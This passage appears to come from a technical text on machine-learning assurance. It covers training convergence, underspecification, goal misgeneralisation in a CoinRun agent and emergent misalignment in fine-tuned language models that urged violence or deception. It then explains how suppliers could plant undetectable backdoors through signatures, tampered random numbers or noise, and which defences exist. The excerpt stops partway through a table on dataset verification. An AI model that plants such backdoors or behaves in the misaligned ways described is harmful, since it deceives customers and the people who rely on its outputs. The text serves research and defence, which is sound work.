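This shortcut works because the sampled gradients are right on average. If every picture has the same chance of selection, the average of ∇fᵢ(w) over the random choice is exactly ∇f(w). *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) calls this the key property that its analysis assumes. If the sampler instead chooses picture i with some other probability pᵢ, the average step follows the gradient of p₁f₁ + … + pₙfₙ, which is a different function. Suppose a bug stops the sampler from ever reading a file that holds 2,000 of the photographs. Training may still converge nicely, but to a minimum for the other 17,829. The builders wouldn't notice from the falling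 loss curve either, because they compute the curve from the same batches. (An attacker who controls the order of the batches can exploit the same assumption, as a later section describes.)

### How close training gets to the minimum

The strongest results are for convex losses. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, so it has no separate valleys in which the search could get stuck. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, assume that each fᵢ is convex and smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a best setting w\*, and let σ measure how much the gradients for individual pictures vary at w\*. After T steps of constant size γ, no larger than 1/(4L),

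expected loss − lowest possible loss ≤ D²/(γT) + 2γσ.

The proof tracks the squared distance from the weights to w\*. Each step reduces it, on average, by at least γ times the current excess loss, apart from a sampling error of at most 2γ²σ. The squared distance starts at D² and can't become negative, so over T steps γ times the total excess loss is at most D² + 2Tγ²σ. Dividing by γT gives the bound on the average excess loss. By convexity, the excess loss at the average of all the weights visited is no larger than this average, so the bound applies to the averaged weights but not necessarily to the last ones.

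Larger steps shrink the first term and increase the second. If the builders fix T in advance and make γ proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink as 1/√T. For example, if D, L and σ all equal 1 and γ = 1/(4√T), the bound is 4.5/√T. The bound is 0.045 after 10,000 steps and 0.0045 after a million, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many steps.

Neural networks don't have convex losses. Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a trained network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so its loss stays the same. If the loss were convex, the weights halfway between these two versions would do at least as well. But the two neurons are identical there, so the network in effect has one fewer neuron and usually does worse.

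For general smooth losses, the theorems guarantee only that the search reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. Each step lowers the loss, on average, by an amount proportional to the squared length of the gradient, minus an error due to sampling. Since the loss can't fall below its minimum, the gradient can't stay large forever. With suitable step sizes, its average squared length after T steps shrinks as 1/√T, so taking a hundred times as many steps reduces the squared length tenfold and the length itself by a factor of only about 3.2. *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World* (Khaled and Richtárik, 2020) gives the rate in terms of the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε, which is proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many steps.

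*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* notes that the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of weights, which is encouraging. But the guarantee is weak, because it is only that the search will probably visit a nearly flat point at least once, and that point may be terrible. For example, suppose a network's neurons output 0 when their input is 0, and all its weights are 0 except the constants added to the final scores. This network gives the same answer for every picture. Yet if those constants match how common each sign type is, the gradient is exactly zero, so this point satisfies the guarantee. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) says that, for non-convex functions, nobody can in general guarantee convergence to the global minimum.

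Special conditions allow more. The best known is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a positive number μ such that, for every w,

f(w) − lowest possible loss ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖² / (2μ).

This condition rules out bad flat points, because wherever the gradient is near zero the loss must be near its minimum. The function t² + 3 sin²(t) satisfies the condition even though it isn't convex. Very wide neural networks can satisfy a version of it in a limited region around their starting weights. Garrigos and Gower give a simple version of the argument, which requires at least as many weights as numbers to fit. The sign reader has ten outputs for each of 19,829 photographs, or 198,290 numbers, so a network with a million weights has enough. Having enough weights doesn't guarantee the condition by itself, and Garrigos and Gower warn that the condition is rather strong.

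| Loss | What gets small | Steps for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Convex and smooth | Excess loss | 100 times as many |
| Convex and smooth, and one setting fits every picture perfectly | Excess loss | 10 times as many |
| Smooth | Squared length of the gradient | 100 times as many |
| Smooth, with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition | Excess loss | 10 times as many |

Even the third row doesn't strictly apply to most of the networks in the previous section, because it assumes smoothness, which rules out the jump in a ReLU's slope at zero.

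In practice the builders may not need any of these theorems. The loss −ln p can't be negative, so if they measure an average training loss of 0.001, they know that the weights are within 0.001 of the global minimum. Large networks often do fit their training data this well. A theorem tells them before training what they will get, which is worth something when training is expensive, but afterwards the measurement is usually better evidence. (An outsider would also want proof that the builders ran the training they describe, which is a matter for the section on trusted hardware.)

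### Models with a proof that nothing beats them

For some simpler models, a computer can find the best possible one and prove that it is the best. A decision tree has a yes-or-no question at each branch and an answer at each leaf. Standard programs build it greedily, choosing the question that best separates the examples and then doing the same within each resulting group, without revising earlier choices. A question that is useless by itself may be excellent in combination with a later one, so a greedy tree can be worse than the best possible tree.

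Suppose there are 100 possible questions and the tree has three levels. It contains seven questions, so there are 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, possible trees. But once a program fixes the top question, it can solve the two halves separately, so finding the best tree takes about 4 × 100³, or 4 million, evaluations of a single question. Branch and bound reduces this further. The program stores the best tree found so far and discards a partly built tree once it can show that no way of finishing it would do better. When no candidates remain, the stored tree is optimal.

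*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys what these methods can now do. Several studies found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. The program CORELS finds optimal rule lists (chains of "if this, then that") from hundreds of thousands of examples, as long as each example has few features. For linear models limited to a certain number of features, exact methods could handle hundreds to a few thousand candidate features in 2016, and a 2026 method that runs on graphics chips handles up to 100,000. Much of this progress comes from general-purpose solvers, which better algorithms and hardware have made between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

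Small models also have better generalisation bounds. With 100 yes-or-no questions to choose from and two possible answers at each of the eight leaves, there are at most 2.56 × 10¹⁶ three-level trees. If we divide the 1% chance of failure equally among them, as in the previous section, the margin for 19,829 examples is about 3.3 percentage points at 99% confidence, whereas the bound for a million-weight network was vacuous.

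This won't help the sign reader. If each question is whether a certain pixel value is above a certain level, there are 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 possible questions, and a three-level tree requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ evaluations. Such a tree also has only eight leaves, so it can't name ten types of sign. Vidal and Ferry accept that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, where people combine hundreds of them. Combinations of optimal trees don't consistently beat combinations of greedy ones, possibly because the optimal trees are too alike. Even with optimal trees, then, a lower training loss for each part doesn't reliably improve the whole system.

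### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose a stop-sign detector computes the score w₁s + w₂b, where s is 1 if the sign is octagonal, b is 1 if there is a junction in the background, and each is 0 otherwise. It answers "stop" if the score is above 0.5. In the training photographs, every stop sign stands at a junction and no other sign does. The loss is the squared difference between the score and its target, which is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else.

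Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 have zero loss. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two measurements always agree in training. Starting from (0.4, −0.4), it ends at (0.9, 0.1), and starting from (−0.4, 0.4), it ends at (0.1, 0.9). The loss is convex and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so the best theorems in the table apply to both runs. Neither detector makes a mistake on held-out photographs from the same source. But at a stop sign on an open road, where the two measurements differ, one detector gives a score of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the car with the second detector does not stop.

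Researchers call a training problem like this underspecified. Very wide networks are especially likely to have this problem. The simple argument for their convergence requires at least as many weights as numbers to fit, and when there are more weights than numbers, the equations usually have infinitely many solutions. Having so many weights makes it easy to reach a minimum, but it also tends to leave open which minimum training reaches.

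The best-known experiments on this are in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, published in 2020. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the pictures. The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions. The team found similar differences in medical imaging and language models. The builders could not have used the ordinary test scores to decide which copy to use.

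Vidal and Ferry are more optimistic about this phenomenon, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. If many models do equally well, builders can choose one that is also simpler, fairer or more robust without losing accuracy. That seems right, but builders need a criterion other than the loss to make that choice. They could also collect photographs of stop signs on open roads to distinguish between the models, but this works only for differences that somebody has thought of.

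### The coin at the end of the level

Underspecification can produce systems that are very good at the wrong task. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

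The coin and the end of the level coincided in training, as the octagon and the junction did. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so no amount of further training on those levels would have separated them. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

This is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills, such as avoiding pits, carry over to the new levels but its apparent goal does not. The word "goal" is debatable, since the agent may just have a strong tendency to move right. This hardly matters for assurance, because either way an agent can earn nearly the highest possible reward in training, keep all its skills, and use them to do something its builders didn't want.

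### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The most surprising examples come from language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure answers. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly or arguing for wiping out humanity. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

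Studies usually measure it by asking the model open-ended questions and having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team found a rate of 20% on eight questions it selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

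Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. They also used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Nearly all the models eventually received close to the maximum reward, so the runs went well by the standards of optimisation theory, but misalignment grew as training went on.

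A lower loss can even go with worse behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the final training loss with the harmlessness of answers to unrelated questions, across several datasets and models. In most cases, models with a lower loss were more misaligned. They then trained one model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, but found no weights that fitted the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in a set of synthetic tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks that the original model had learned well.

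Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. They saved copies of their models every few steps and looked for the last one that was not yet significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the copy came from step 8 of 40 and had learned 93.3% of the task. They conclude that the problem comes from training for too long, and that stopping early avoids it.

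These findings are compatible. A model's score on the task can level off while the loss keeps falling, because −ln p falls further as the model becomes more confident in answers that already pass. Most of the misalignment may arise in this last stretch of training. If so, early stopping works by leaving the loss above its minimum, which counts against treating closeness to the minimum as a trust factor. The safe points are also less certain than they sound, because failing to find a significant difference in 720 answers doesn't show that there isn't one.

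### How large the effect is, and what causes it

Measured rates of misalignment after fine-tuning vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and found increased misalignment with both seeds in only two models, which had 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Across all 12 models, the effect was stronger in larger ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on insecure code made four large models less aligned.

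By contrast, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate),

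so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both ends need some care. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mere incompetence. Qwen's architecture meant that the fine-tuning method reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so training may have had less effect on it.

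The disagreement about size may be smaller than it looks. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, which agrees with what Schreiber and Goldstein saw in small models. Bad advice seems to affect small models much more than insecure code does.

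Some of the variation comes from measurement. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, re-scored identical answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. So a rate of 5% or 6% is not, by itself, evidence that a model learned anything harmful from its training data. A rate of 40% is much harder to explain away. Comparisons with matched harmless data also help, and Domingues and colleagues, who ran them for 12 of their 13 datasets, found almost no effect from the harmless versions.

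There are two main explanations. Wang and colleagues argue that training on bad answers strengthens a "persona", a pattern of behaviour the model learned from its original training text. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into simpler components and found one that they associate with toxic characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models better aligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, although they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

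Erosion of safety training is probably only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to lose, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Forgetting may still explain much of the effect of harmless data, where the rates are low.

### Evidence about behaviour

A convergence theorem applies equally to the model trained on secure code and the one trained on insecure code, because it concerns the loss, which can be low for both. The claim that a model behaves well is a separate one and needs support from observations of its behaviour. These experiments also show that such observations can easily mislead.

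Two models with the same misalignment score can behave differently. For example, one might flatter users while the other deceives them. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In the typical pair, the largest difference in any one behaviour was 0.28 on their scale, about four times what chance would produce.

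Repairs to a misaligned model can also look more effective than they are. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice made Qwen2.5-14B behave well again, and that it continued to behave well when they retrained it on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

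In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with testing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a question about a boring road trip to one about a boring fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code data.

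The researchers also trained models on mixtures of the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when they asked the model to write each answer inside a Python template. Without the template, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even for models trained on 90% insecure code.

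## Proofs that some faults cannot be detected

The model that misbehaved only inside a Python template had a hidden fault that the researchers found by asking the right questions. But cryptographers have proved that a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will reveal, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company could train it so that a small change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval, and then sell that change to applicants. The bank can measure accuracy on held-out applications, but almost none of these will contain the change.

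A dishonest training procedure can plant a backdoor in a model and return the model with a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer by altering any input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish these models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. Its advantage over guessing must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power as n grows.

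### A hidden lock

Suppose the company adds a part to the network that checks each input for a secret 128-bit pattern. This part decides the answer if the pattern is present, and the original network decides it otherwise. An ordinary input matches by chance with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An inspector who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a match. But anyone who reads the network can see the pattern and use it.

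Digital signatures solve this problem for the company. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. The company puts the public key in the network and keeps the private one. The network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and if the signature is valid, it gives the answer the message specifies. In the sign reader, a 512-bit signature would fit into the last bit of each of 512 pixel values, changing each value by at most one brightness step.

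The honestly trained and backdoored models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input by querying the model would mean forging a signature without the private key, so any efficient way of telling the models apart by queries could also be used to forge signatures efficiently. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them. Assuming they exist, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a backdoor that is undetectable by queries. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

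An inspector who reads the weights may still recognise the part that checks signatures. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working backdoor of this kind for image classification. Its main drawback was the computation that the signatures required, so slow answers might also reveal the backdoor.

### When the weights look right

A second construction withstands even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, an older method that uses a network with one hidden layer:

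h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. The builders draw each gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ from a uniform distribution, and training changes only the output weights wᵢ.

A dishonest company chooses a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that they look normal but gᵢ·k is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

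An inspector could detect this only by noticing that the vectors gᵢ bunch into thin layers along one unknown direction. Telling such vectors from normally distributed ones is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. If that problem could be solved efficiently, a quantum computer could efficiently find approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. If these lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then for any data distribution the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who sees everything. For d inputs and any ε > 0, the key can change as few as d^ε of them, by a total distance of at most d^ε.

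Goldwasser and colleagues state that the company runs the specified algorithm on the specified data. It tampers only with the random numbers, and showing these to the customer afterwards doesn't reveal the tampering.

This is close to a direct counterexample to the claim that the four conditions are sufficient. Theorems justify random Fourier features, and the held-out bound applies to the finished model. Training the output weights can be a convex problem, so the strongest convergence theorems apply. The customer can supply the data and demand proof that the machine ran exactly the agreed algorithm on it. The model can meet all four conditions and still contain a backdoor, because none of them covers the random numbers. Extending the hardware condition to certify where those numbers came from would close this gap.

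### Does the backdoor work?

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements the construction with ordinary scientific software. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. With better parameters, the backdoor key changed more than 99% of the model's answers. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no significant difference from clean models.

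These tests are weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The networks had at most 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues caution that they did not choose these sizes to make the lattice problem hard. They also didn't test an inspector who adapts each query to the previous answers, a case the theorem covers only for large enough networks. They add that an owner who uses the backdoor repeatedly adds the same vector each time, which could leave a pattern in the logs. Anyone who obtains one input both with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get this vector, and then use the backdoor too.

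A bigger weakness is that the key may give its holder little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that are at least as effective. The experiment by Collins and colleagues seems to support this, because a random fake key changed 49% of the answers. A stranger could therefore expect to change an answer in about two tries. The four conditions are still inadequate, though, because this suggests that even an honestly trained model of this type could meet all of them while anyone could change its answers.

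### Certifying robustness by inspection

Suppose an ideal training algorithm always produced robust models, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to a backdoored model would then have a nearby input with a different answer. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no efficient program could certify all the robust models and none of the backdoored ones, because it would then be detecting the backdoor. A program that never wrongly certified a backdoored model would have to reject nearly all the robust models as well.

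Existing robustness certificates are still valid. Formal verifiers avoid the contradiction because they can take exponential time or stop without an answer, and randomised smoothing avoids it by replacing the model with a smoothed one. The argument also holds only if honest training produces robust models. It apparently does not for networks with random Fourier features, so a program that never issued a certificate would be correct for them.

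### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks that meet three constraints. The first layer multiplies the input by a frozen random matrix, producing fewer numbers than the input contains. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by too much. Each input consists of whole numbers from a limited range. By changing only how it generates the first layer, the company gains a vector that it can add to any input while barely changing the output. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close without the vector.

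No detector can do well against this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. A detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of values they are compressed to. If the sign reader compressed its 3,072 inputs to 30 numbers, this bound would be about 0.1. Given equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, a detector would be right about 55% of the time at best. But the fault would be almost harmless in a sign reader, because the two pictures would differ by only one brightness step in each pixel value and should get the same answer anyway. It would matter more in systems where a change of one unit in an input is meaningful.

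*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies networks closer to those people use. The attack alters the final layers of trained image classifiers, including ones that classify German traffic signs, and hides the change under random noise. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Further training on clean data only sometimes removed the backdoor. But the attack also lowered accuracy by about 1.5 to 8 percentage points, which a careful customer might notice.

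The proof of Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same noise added, not with the original. They argue that this is fair, because the noisy model gives the same answers as the original and a sound detector shouldn't reject it. That is a reasonable definition of a detector, but a customer can be stricter. A customer who can detect the noise could refuse all noisy models and lose little, since honest suppliers have no obvious reason to add it.

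| Construction | Models it covers | What the inspector may use | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | All weights and data, efficient algorithms | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random first layer | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All weights, unlimited computation | Nothing for hiding the backdoor, but lattice problems must be hard for the key to give an advantage |
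| Change hidden in noise | Trained image classifiers | All weights, efficient algorithms | Finding a sparse pattern in noisy data (sparse PCA) is hard |

The results for language models are weaker. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, to plant undetectable backdoors in language models. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this technique is far from practical, and that even the models without a backdoor in the comparison must contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a language model backdoor that nobody can trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights. However, the construction does not fully hide the backdoor's presence from someone who reads the weights. Neither result shows that a supplier could plant a provably undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model.

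### Controlling the random numbers

The most direct defence against these attacks is for the customer to supply the random numbers. Several servers could also generate them jointly. Each server commits to a secret number before seeing the others, and the sum of these numbers is random as long as one server is honest. The company would then have to prove that it used the random numbers in the agreed algorithm, which takes considerably more computation than training alone.

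Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit. Checking that the company ran the requested training works only if the customer knows exactly what to request and is just renting computers. A customer who is paying for expertise can't write down the algorithm in advance, so the company could design a backdoor into it.

Customers could instead train the model themselves, but they would then have to do the work they wanted to outsource. They would still need a trustworthy source of random numbers.

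A defence that takes less effort is to train the delivered model a little more to try to destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. Any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a proportional increase in size, so that it computes the same function but its gradient is zero for every loss. Gradient descent then never changes it. The rewritten network also perfectly satisfies the usual guarantee for non-convex training. However, an inspector who computed the gradient would probably be suspicious, so this method doesn't have the same guarantee of secrecy.

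### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, suggested treating models without first checking them for faults, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs. Randomised smoothing is one possible treatment. The 512-bit signature in the sign reader moves a picture by a distance of at most √512/255, or about 0.09, well inside the certified radius of 0.58 from the earlier example. Noise would scramble the signature, and the smoothed model would ignore it. But if the company knows how much noise to expect, it can make larger changes and use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives.

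*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another limit of smoothing. A company that wants the wrong answer for one picture can corrupt the answers for the entire region around it. Smoothing then averages wrong answers and returns a wrong one. The corruption would hardly affect measured accuracy, because so few of the pictures the model will receive fall in that region.

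Their alternative is to run the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one. For example, suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, choose a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results. Each of the three calls fails with probability 15%, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

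*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* extends this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function. The method queries the model at random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from the answers, then repeats this and takes the median. The result is provably almost independent of what the supplier did, provided that the model is accurate on average, which the customer can test. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Similar results hold for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

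The assumptions concern the true answers rather than the supplier, which is an advantage, but they are hard to meet. With n inputs, the basic linear method guarantees an error of at most δ only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). For 3,072 inputs, the model's error must usually be at most 1/61,440 of the error the customer will accept. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. Pictures spread evenly in this way are random static, so the method would have to infer what a stop sign is from the sign reader's outputs on static.

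### The consistent reasoning paradox

Even without an attacker, some problems defeat every program that always gives an answer. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, call an AI consistent if it correctly answers every sentence that describes the same problem. They prove that there are collections of simple arithmetic problems with these properties:

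1. If each problem comes in only one wording, some AI answers every problem correctly.
2. Any AI that always answers, and accepts every equivalent wording, is wrong infinitely often. More time and memory do not help.
3. Deciding whether that AI was wrong is strictly harder than solving the problems, and no randomised method can do it with probability above one half on every input.
4. For some choice of at most one wording per problem, an AI answers them all correctly, but for one of them no AI can give a correct proof of the answer.
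5. Some AI accepts every wording and a time limit, and replies within the limit with either a correct answer and proof or "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem that has a single solution.

One of their examples concerns two treatments that deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂. The patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time, so they should receive only the faster treatment. If the rates are equal, any combination will do. This is difficult because the wording of the problem may describe a rate by a program that produces closer and closer approximations to it.

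A troublemaker can set a₁ to 1/2 and write a program for a₂ that outputs 1/2 while it simulates the AI on this same question. Once the simulated AI recommends a treatment, the program shifts a₂ very slightly to make the other treatment faster. Such a question contains the AI's own program, which helps to explain the paper's bound, under which there are N questions that the AI fails, each of length at most length(AI) + ε + log N, where ε is at most 3,300 in the programming language MATLAB.

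The mistake in this example would barely matter, because a patient given the wrong treatment loses only a tiny fraction of a second. The paradox is also irrelevant to the sign reader, which has a finite number of possible inputs (256^3,072). It cannot fail on infinitely many of them, and a large enough table could in principle store the right answer for every picture. The theorem is more relevant to a general assistant that accepts mathematical questions of any length.

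Bastounis and colleagues define a trustworthy AI as one that never answers incorrectly, and conclude that a trustworthy general AI must be able to say "I don't know". This follows from their definition, but people can also reasonably rely on a system that is occasionally wrong. The paper's claim that a trustworthy general AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" is easy to misread. The theorem rules out a method that beats guessing on every input, including the troublemaker's, but an AI could still judge its ordinary answers very well.

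Letting a sign reader decline to answer wouldn't stop the signature backdoor, because whoever planted the backdoor could make the model give a confident wrong answer. The option would still be useful in other cases, for instance when snow covers a sign.

### What digital hardware can compute

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, ask when digital hardware can run an algorithm transparently. Computers represent real numbers by approximations, and one number has many representations. They call an implementation transparent if its result depends only on the number, not on its representation. They prove that a function f has a transparent implementation on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, if and only if f is computable. A function f is computable if a program can turn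 increasingly accurate approximations of x into increasingly accurate approximations of f(x), with a known limit on the error.

A trained neural network passes this test as long as its activation function does, and ReLU does. The sign reader's ten scores are therefore computable. But if the pixel values can be any real numbers, choosing the largest score is not computable, because two scores might agree to every digit computed so far. No classifier with more than one possible answer can be transparent in this sense on all real inputs. In practice, however, pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the weights have finitely many digits, so a computer can calculate the scores exactly and break ties by a fixed rule.

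Their negative theorem concerns reconstructing an image x from measurements y = Ax + noise, as a medical scanner does. Basis pursuit, a standard method, looks for the x with the smallest sum of absolute values such that Ax is within a distance ε of y. If there are at least two unknowns and fewer measurements than unknowns, then for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4, no Turing machine can find a solution for every A and y. The same is true of a related method, the square-root lasso, for any fixed rational value of its parameter between 0 and 5/4. So no transparent algorithm solves either problem in general.

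The theorem concerns programs that must work for every A. A particular scanner has one A, or a few, and the theorem doesn't rule out a reliable program for those. Boche and colleagues say that a trustworthy solver may require a sufficiently narrow problem. They also prove that a machine with exact real arithmetic could solve basis pursuit for real numbers, and suggest that analogue computers might have an advantage. But they concede that physical noise may make such machines impossible to build, and the model they use can't compute square roots.

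They accept that people might adopt self-driving cars without such a guarantee, simply because the cars reduce accidents. They would still say that these cars severely lack trustworthiness, but a long record of fewer accidents is better evidence than computability that a car deserves to be relied on.

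## Dataset audits and poisoning experiments: what a verified dataset guarantees

The supplier in the previous section could plant backdoors without bad data, by tampering with the random numbers or the network. Tampering with data is often easier, since many datasets come from the public web, where anyone can add to them. The usual remedy is to verify the dataset, but "verified" can mean at least four different things.

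| What "verified" means | How builders check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The files are unaltered | Hashes and signatures | Whether the files were any good to begin with |
| The origin is on record | Signed manifests | Whether the record is true and the source honest |
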